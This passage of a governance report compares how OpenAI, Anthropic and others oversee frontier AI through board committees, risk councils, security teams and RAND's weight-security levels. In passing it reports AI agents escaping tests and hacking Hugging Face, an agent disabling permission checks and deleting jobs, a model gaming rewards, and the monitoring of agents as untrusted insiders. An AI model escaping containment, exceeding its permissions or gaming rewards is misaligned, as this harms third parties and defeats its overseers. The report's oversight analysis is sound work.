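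The share prospectus addressed part of this objection. Zvi Mowshowitz read it closely and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on certain special matters through their own share class. Outside investors therefore can't remove the trust on their own, but the insiders it is supposed to restrain may be able to if they act together. This arrangement protects against a takeover by impatient shareholders, but it would help much less if founders and staff agreed on a release that the trustees thought reckless.

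Since its flotation, Anthropic has counted as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust controls most of its board. This exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. At OpenAI, the memorandum requires a nominating committee made up solely of independent directors.

### What it may stop

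When the SSC started in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The legal basis for this authority was a written board resolution, which OpenAI has not published and which the board could have changed.

The 2025 agreements made the power wider and harder to withdraw. Paragraph 11 of the California memorandum confirms that the SSC can require safeguards and can even stop a release, including when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would let the model go out. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides on changes to the framework that contains those thresholds, so if the committee could step in only when a model crossed a threshold, managers could reduce its power by raising the threshold.

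Under paragraph 9, the company and the Foundation must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. The extent of that role depends on the contract, which is not public either. OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. A release clearly counts, and a training run, a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off or a contract with the Pentagon might. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

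The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why this vagueness matters. The models were under test inside OpenAI, so the power to halt a release, the only one the memorandum spells out in detail, would not have helped. The SSC's remit does cover "model development", and its approval right may extend to dangerous tests. A company designing such a committee today would do better to state in writing that the committee can also stop internal use, testing and training.

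OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the clause does not require consent or specify what happens if the attorney general objects.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the SSC had formally requested two delays and met no pushback.

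Nothing comparable is public for Anthropic's safety and risk committee. The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval is the clearest written requirement before a release, and Frazier found no explicit mandate in the prospectus for the board to decide. Directors who want to block a release would need to use the board's general authority over management, which takes four of seven votes. They would also have a different duty from their counterparts at OpenAI. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, so they may lawfully give some weight to what a delay would cost.

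The trust is even further removed from individual decisions. Its trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirmed from the prospectus. If they opposed a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. This may change a company's direction over a year, but it is too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

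### What it learns and what it publishes

As chair of the SSC, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information that the company's board regularly gets, and any other information it gets about AI safety and security. What he receives depends on what managers send to the board, because the memorandum gives him no separate right to hear about an incident that nobody reports to the company's directors.

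According to OpenAI's September 2024 announcement, company leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee also gets regular reports on how models behave after release and meets representatives of the safety and security teams. Those meetings may be the most valuable of these arrangements, because the committee can learn things that senior managers have left out. But OpenAI has published no triggers or deadlines for telling the committee about problems.

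It is therefore unclear what the SSC knew in the summer of 2026. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test but advised that the test did not need to stop. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed in July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this warning or earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation. A simple written rule would have given the committee an earlier chance to act. Such a rule could, for example, entitle the chair to a call on the same day that a model escapes a closed test environment.

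At Anthropic, the trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also provides for them to be briefed and gives them a say over outside reviewers. Their say over reviewers could be useful because a reviewer chosen by management has a reason to be lenient.

The public learns much less than the committees do. The California memorandum requires OpenAI's company to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, but it sets no exact date and does not require the report to mention the SSC. No report had appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September 2026. The group asked that the first report cover when the SSC had used its authority, how the SSC had heard about incidents and what resources it had.

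OpenAI also has to make members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter. The requirement does not cover SSC members, although they should know the most about what the agreement was written to protect.

### What staff it has

All SSC members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The publicly known hires work on grants and general operations. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

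OpenAI does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. The nearest thing to a reply is testimony that Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave in the Musk trial before the group published its review. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is a reasonable account of who should do the research, but it does not explain who helps the SSC to check it.

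If the SSC lacks staff, the Foundation could get them from the company. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. Any shortage is therefore probably because the Foundation's directors haven't asked for more staff. Most of those directors also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay for them.

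A committee can borrow employees from the company, hire its own or pay outside experts. Borrowed employees know the systems and can start at once, but they return to managers whose work they may have criticised. A committee's own staff are easier to trust but take longer to become useful. Outside experts fall between the two in both respects. OpenAI's original committee planned to consult several, including Rob Joyce, a former government cybersecurity official. Even two or three full-time people could read the complete test reports before a release and ask the testers for missing results. Directors with other jobs are unlikely to have time for that in the few days between the final tests and a launch.

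### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had about as strong a legal position as a safety-minded board could want. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They could also dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and they did, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

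Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return. So did venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. None of them could outvote the directors, but a board cannot order people to keep working for a company or funding it, and Altman returned within days.

The outside review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The two are hard to separate completely, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety. But the board never told staff and investors that a particular product was too dangerous to release, so nobody knows how they would have responded.

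Some critics think the attempt did harm. According to a paper covered by Fortune (2026), the directors put investors at risk and defeated their own purpose, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left. Those people did leave, but the argument depends on the assumption that things would have gone better if the board had done nothing, which nobody can know.

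The episode suggests that a committee needs powers short of dismissing the chief executive. Halting a release costs money and annoys people, but employees don't have to choose between their directors and their boss. Kolter's testimony that the SSC met no pushback over its two delays fits this view, though the evidence is limited because the public does not know how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

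Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients in 2023 that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could happen. Anthropic has since warned investors in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

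The directors the trust selected now have enough votes to dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If they did, they would face employees with valuable shares, as OpenAI's board did. They would also face founders who hold a majority of the general shareholder votes and could try to win over the employees and overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff and investors had to use threats and persuasion to reverse their board's decision, but Anthropic's insiders might be able to do it with their votes.

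## Setting up a risk body among executives

Directors work part-time, so executives make most decisions about tests, training runs and releases, often within days. An executive risk body lets someone other than a plan's advocates examine the danger before the company goes ahead.

OpenAI has a group that advises the chief executive, while Anthropic relies heavily on the approval of a single officer. Google DeepMind has two councils; Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board. How much these bodies can achieve depends on who sits on them and who chairs them, whether they advise or decide, and who controls their members' careers.

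### How a model passes through OpenAI's chain

OpenAI set out its decision chain in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. It has six steps:

1. Staff establish whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and also agents for in-house use if they are a substantial advance. A change to an existing model can count too, for instance if customers may now retrain it on their own data. In unclear cases the SAG decides.
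2. Staff run automated tests with warning levels that they have fixed in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
3. The SAG judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. It can look beyond the scores, for example at how sound the tests were. If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.
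4. If the model has reached one of those levels, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The SAG then makes its recommendation.
5. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model, and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

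The SAG mostly advises, but it also decides unclear cases and approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's descriptions of how a capability could lead to severe harm. Approving them gives the SAG considerable power, because staff are unlikely to test for a danger that the threat models leave out.

The framework does not specify the SAG's size, quorum or voting rule. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group can still produce a recommendation, but it may reflect only the chair's view. Management expects the chair's role to rotate. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favours an extra safeguard over a long delay.

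An advisory body has more influence if other people can find out what it advised. OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, except for highly sensitive details. A chief executive who overruled the group would expect questions from staff. The public learns less than employees can, and when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it did not say whether the SAG had made that judgement.

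### Who has the final say at OpenAI

Accounts differ on whether the chief executive or the SSC has the final say over a release. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions", and none of the six steps requires the SSC's consent. But the agreement OpenAI signed with California in October 2025, six months after the framework, lets the SSC halt a release. The chief executive's decision therefore stands unless the SSC or the board intervenes. The unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company may give the SSC a larger role.

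The framework doesn't limit whom the chief executive may choose as a delegate. The delegate could be the head of research, who would accept the risk of a model their own department built. A company that copies the arrangement could prevent this by barring executives who run research or product development from serving as delegate.

### What has changed since August 2026

On August 18, 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework because the company needed an approach that went beyond the current text.

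The April 2025 version nevertheless still appears to be in force. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new training rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, OpenAI described a safety review before each stage of a model's life. It wrote that the SAG "may" review the resulting judgements and that the SSC oversees them. This is looser than the existing framework, under which the SAG reviews the reports on every covered release.

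The larger change concerns training. The six steps mostly lead up to a release, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The framework lets OpenAI assess a model during development if forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk, but that depends on a good forecast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

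OpenAI now argues that a developer should produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would form a *safety case*, an organised argument about the risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because nobody can yet make a safety case for AI that is as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

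Under OpenAI's proposals, as summarised in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, such as a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI has begun to put these proposals into practice and expects to adjust them.

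A personal veto would be stronger than anything the SAG has, because the head of safety could stop a run even if every colleague from research disagreed. Using it would still take some courage, since the head of safety has to work with the same colleagues the next day and a halted run may leave expensive chips idle.

The guidelines also change the default when nobody acts. A model is released if no one intervenes after the chief executive approves it, but a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time. OpenAI already has a similar rule for its monitoring system. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

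### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. The company wrote at the time that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the most severe risks | Compliance with California's SB 53 and the EU Code |
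| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that speeds up AI research | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or delegate | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |
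| Who oversees | SSC and board | Board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes |
| Who handles changes | SAG recommends, chief executive or delegate decides | Legal department runs the process; the SSC and OpenAI Ireland's board see material changes |

The newer document is narrower in purpose and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, but it also deals with smaller disasters and manipulation. It adds little to the decision chain. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification "as available and appropriate", so the company could apparently write one without them. The list of conditions is useful because a reviewer can later check whether any of them has come true.

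OpenAI Ireland is the company's legal provider of these models in the EU, so its directors have the oversight role there. The document gives them no explicit power to stop a release. It also doesn't identify the executives who own, monitor and audit the risks, roles the EU Code's scheme requires. The document is only a public summary for European purposes, so the full version may name them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

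Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, much of the work that OpenAI gives to the SAG and its chief executive. The officer must approve a release and, with Anthropic's chief executive, proposes changes to the scaling policy for the board to decide on.

A single officer can act quickly because there is no need to negotiate a compromise, and everyone knows afterwards who approved the release. But a group with a biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer is more likely than one person to notice that a test has left something out.

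In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models and has the standing to refuse the chief executive, which a middle manager would find difficult. But that person also has a large personal stake in the company and reasons to want the research to continue. If Anthropic counts this officer as the executive who monitors risk under the EU Code, the officer must not also run research.

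The 2026 versions of the policy strengthened the position somewhat. Version 3.1, issued in April, clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it, so an officer who wants to stop a project doesn't have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In March, Anthropic also published a procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might breach the policy. This may reveal problems earlier, since many people hesitate to accuse a colleague formally.

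In 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts at a task. Anthropic judged that each lapse had posed minimal risk at most. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed work.

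The review counts in Anthropic's favour, because few companies publicly list their own failures. The remedy, a longer interval, is harder to judge. It may well produce better tests, but it also meant that the company responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it. That is a good reason to have the board approve policy changes, as Anthropic does, and to have someone outside management explain to the board what would be lost with each change.

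Under a non-binding 2024 plan, Anthropic's Executive Risk Council would regularly check whether the company's security programs comply with its contracts, internal policies and legal duties.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42

Google DeepMind divides the work between two bodies. According to the company's descriptions from 2025, its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council focuses on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, and recommends safety measures. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led that council.

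Both councils can have more than an advisory role. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which a suitable governance body must review and approve. The framework gave the two councils and a compliance council at Google as examples, but did not specify which of them decides in a given case. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version that September, which covers more kinds of risk and revises the assessment process, and the company updated its announcement in April 2026. King has therefore helped both to present the rules and to chair a body that applies them. The 2025 descriptions name the councils' leaders but not their full membership, and do not explain how the councils would settle a disagreement.

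Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board, with representatives of both, to review the most capable models before either company deployed them. Neither chief executive controls such a board alone, and each company has a reason to worry about the other's mistakes, but both earn money from the same models. The companies' early descriptions did not name the members or explain how they vote. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework includes the board in OpenAI's decision process, so readers cannot tell from these documents whether a release still needs the board's approval.

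G42's 2025 framework puts four officers on a Frontier AI Governance Board: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They review safety protocols, risk assessments and escalation decisions. Judging by their titles, none of them runs research or sales. That makes the board more independent than a group of research leaders, but its members have to rely on engineers to explain what test results mean.

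OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council advises the company and has no part in release decisions, though its name makes it easy to confuse with these executive bodies. Its members are outside cyber defenders who can tell OpenAI how attackers work and which safeguards would hinder legitimate security research. When OpenAI announced the council, it was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton.

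### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A committee like the SAG depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did much of that work, assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, retold the report and added OpenAI's reply the next day.

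A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The spokesperson said the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, senior staff in charge of particular subjects now do the work, but the accounts differ on whether a team still oversees them. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has an overall view, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

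The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are the three risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so each tracked risk has an owner. But the framework also lists dangers that cut across them, such as a model that deliberately does badly in tests or undermines its own safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in involved both hacking skill and long independent action, so a specialist in either might have seen only part of the danger. If nobody below Jain is responsible for such combinations, Jain or the SAG has to spot them.

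OpenAI's documents leave the structure partly unclear. In May 2026 its governance framework listed a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems as separate people who could propose changes. The August statement named only Jain as the leader the others report to, and did not specify who Jain reports to.

### Safety staff inside or outside research

The dispute is partly about whether safety staff should work in the research teams or in a separate unit. The best argument for putting them in research is that they learn about problems early. Specialists who work with a model every day may notice that it has become good at hacking before anyone schedules a formal test. They can also change how the company trains a model, whereas a reviewer who arrives shortly before release can usually only ask for more safeguards or a delay.

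Recent events at OpenAI support this to some extent. The concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra came from researchers during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain, the head of safety systems, then explained the reasons publicly. Close contact between researchers and safety staff seems to have worked in that case, though the report does not show who made the decision.

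It also helps if the person who sets a safety requirement can tell researchers to meet it. Amelia Glaese is a vice president at OpenAI whose title covers both research and safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, she said staff could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported.

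The main argument for a separate unit concerns incentives. A head of research who wants to finish a training run also controls promotions and computing time in the department, so safety staff there may soften an unwelcome finding without anyone asking them to. They can also come to share their colleagues' assumptions. OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped, and people who had spent months with its researchers might have made the same mistake. A separate unit can compare results across projects and keep asking for computing power when a research team would rather use it for the next model.

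Separating the risk unit from researchers also has drawbacks. Researchers may treat the unit as an obstacle and send it only what the rules require. The unit then learns about a danger late and must either guess or delay everyone. Talented specialists may also avoid a department that reviews other people's models but never builds anything.

The better arrangement depends largely on which problem is more common. Safety staff should be closer to research if they miss dangers because they lack information, but they need a different boss if they know about dangers and cannot get anyone to act. The monitoring gap in OpenAI's public record is some evidence of the first problem. Evidence of the second is harder to find because employees who keep quiet leave no record.

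The EU Code allows specialists to work inside research teams as long as at least one executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development. That executive could decide the specialists' pay and promotion, and receive their test results at the same time as the head of research. The specialists would still hear about problems early, and a research manager would find it harder to hold back a bad result. But each specialist would have two bosses, so the company would have to decide in advance whose instructions count when a test could delay a launch.

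## Building an in-house security team

A committee can delay a model's release, but the delay achieves little if a thief has already copied the model. Security teams have traditionally worked to keep thieves out. At an AI company, the team also has to find customers who use the company's models to attack other people. Since 2026, it has had to treat the company's own AI agents as possible intruders too.

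### The jobs

Model weights are the most valuable thing to guard. The nonprofit research organisation RAND explained why in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who stole the weights would need only enough computing power to run them, and nobody could restrict or monitor how they used them.

The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. They take up terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. At a limit of, say, 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need more than two days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists nine other controls. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

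Employees are harder to guard against because many of them need access to do their work. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the model weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes easing the conflict by having researchers use the weights through a restricted software interface, which lets them run the model but makes the weights hard to copy.

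The security team also monitors and patches the company's computers and networks. One neglected machine can make protections elsewhere useless, since a thief will take the weights from wherever they are least protected. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

Customers who misuse a model may never send a request that looks criminal by itself, so investigators search for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Some customers try to copy the model by *distilling* it, which means training their own model on its answers. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a distillation campaign.

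Investigators can only find such patterns if the company stores its customers' requests. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is. This will displease customers who chose Anthropic expecting it to keep nothing.

Agents are hard to guard against because they start inside the network, often with valid credentials. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm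 this because no one was monitoring the agents or the employee's AI use.

### Who does each job

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, insiders and infrastructure | Security team under the chief information security officer | Security team | Google's central security engineers and Google DeepMind's security staff |
| Misuse by customers | Intelligence and investigations team | Threat Intelligence Team | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
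| The company's own agents | Safety, security and research teams | Security team, with safety researchers who review suspicious activity | Google DeepMind's safety and security staff |

Responsibility for agents is the least settled. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 50 suspicious sequences of agent activity a week, and AI control researchers review them by hand. AI control is the study of how to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. Google DeepMind's safety researchers proposed in 2025 that a company should treat a model much like an untrusted insider, which would give the security team a large part of the work.

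Little is public about whom the heads of these teams report to. OpenAI's head of security no longer sits on the SSC. Anthropic's safety policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the policy gets enough resources. That probably gives the officer some influence over security spending, but the policy does not put the head of security under the officer. Google DeepMind's head of security, Four Flynn, was one of the three people who announced its latest safety framework, so security has at least some role in the framework.

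### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gave companies and governments a common scale for the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, scoring it from 1 to 5. Each class has a corresponding security level, and a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the method that the defence blocks. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

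| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it asks of the security team | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic ability to respond to incidents | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Qualified staff available at all times, and regular outside reviews | Not specified |
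| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Experience with skilled, persistent intruders, and a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Ability to discover unknown software flaws, and authority not to compromise on security | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Readiness to let a service stay down rather than weaken its protection | 8 |

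The top two levels differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into an operation. The leading cyber powers can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, is an attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

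The upper levels are informed guesses. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. Measures that would slow research were especially controversial. RAND describes the lists as a starting point for security teams, not a standard to certify against.

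The scale also covers only the theft of weights. A company could protect its weights at SL4 and still let an agent attack someone else during a careless test.

### What the companies claim

Companies generally do not publish a RAND security level for their current systems. Anthropic comes close by naming the attackers it expects to stop. Its ASL-3 protections, which apply to its more dangerous models, cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover states that target the company, or insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. By RAND's definitions, that puts Anthropic somewhere between SL2 and SL3, since SL3 should also stop disgruntled employees.

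Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept these exclusions. According to ai.rud.is, the company also stated in the report that no frontier AI developer could currently stop such insiders and state attackers. This admission is unusually frank, but the public version omits caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six.

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry once models can do the work of the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can largely automate AI research. It does not promise to reach that level on its own. Google DeepMind's framework also recommends up to SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets security requirements in its own terms.

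Anthropic's timetable for securing its systems is tight. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. But its target date for broadly hardening its systems is July 1, 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by then. In May 2026 the company doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, although it had done less work on the corresponding physical security.

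There is little outside evidence about in-house security teams. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

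An employee of METR also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Neither episode tested whether a skilled thief could steal the weights. To judge that, the public has to rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions.

### One team or two

An AI company runs ordinary office systems, such as email and payroll, alongside research systems full of experimental code. It can protect both with one security team or give research a team of its own. Specialists who work beside researchers understand the computing clusters and can suggest protections people will actually use. However, an attack may cross from one team's systems to the other's, for example when an intruder steals a password from an office laptop and uses it on a cluster.

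OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window*, a post of August 17, 2026, that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had penetrated both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's live systems. The agents combined previously unknown software flaws with passwords that had leaked onto the internet.

Anthropic's security team spent the spring strengthening the company's own systems. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In the incidents it disclosed in July, Claude was running in an outside tester's environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

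Anthropic now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards to keep the test environment off the internet by default and to check this before every evaluation. Before the real test begins, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. In their prompts, testers should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. In the July incidents, Claude was wrongly told that it had no access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

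Having someone responsible for every place where a model runs, including a contractor's computers, matters more than how a company divides the work. If a company has two teams, they should at least share their logs and agree in advance on who leads when an intruder moves from one team's systems to the other's.

### Who may stop a researcher's run

A training run or large test can occupy thousands of expensive chips, so researchers will resist interrupting it for what may be a false alarm. RAND's SL4 requires a security team with the authority to refuse to compromise on security for the sake of other departments.

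Anthropic's security team exercised something like this authority in April 2026, when it led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort cut the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, and made the computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default.

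That was a planned campaign, and it must have had senior management's support. It doesn't show what would happen if a single security engineer wanted to stop an important run outside working hours. Anthropic has since automated part of that decision. During its hacking tests, a monitoring model checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after the July incidents while it built a similar monitor, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August.

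A sensible arrangement would let the security team pause a training run without permission but require research and security to agree before it resumes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts works in much the same way. Pausing usually sets training back less than researchers fear, because it can restart from a saved copy. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model had learned to game its rewards. That is a real loss, but a small one compared with an intrusion at another company.

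### How much triage to leave to AI

Security systems produce far more alerts than people can read, so security teams need *triage*, a first sorting of the alerts that matter from those that don't. According to Brockman, AI now does almost all of this at OpenAI before a person gets involved. The company is also connecting some alerts to automatic responses with fixed limits, while people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact.

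This was part of a wider strategy that Brockman described in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models check new code for vulnerabilities before it goes into use. They also search the company's systems for routes an attacker could take, such as accounts with more access than they need. OpenAI is also designing its systems so that a catastrophe can happen only if several independent controls fail at once, an approach that is less novel but probably just as important.

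The main argument for AI triage is speed, since an agent can try many attacks in the time an analyst takes to open a log file. Brockman says he asked a model to check his simple personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. OpenAI sells such tools, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Brockman also gives no figures for how many real attacks the AI triage misses.

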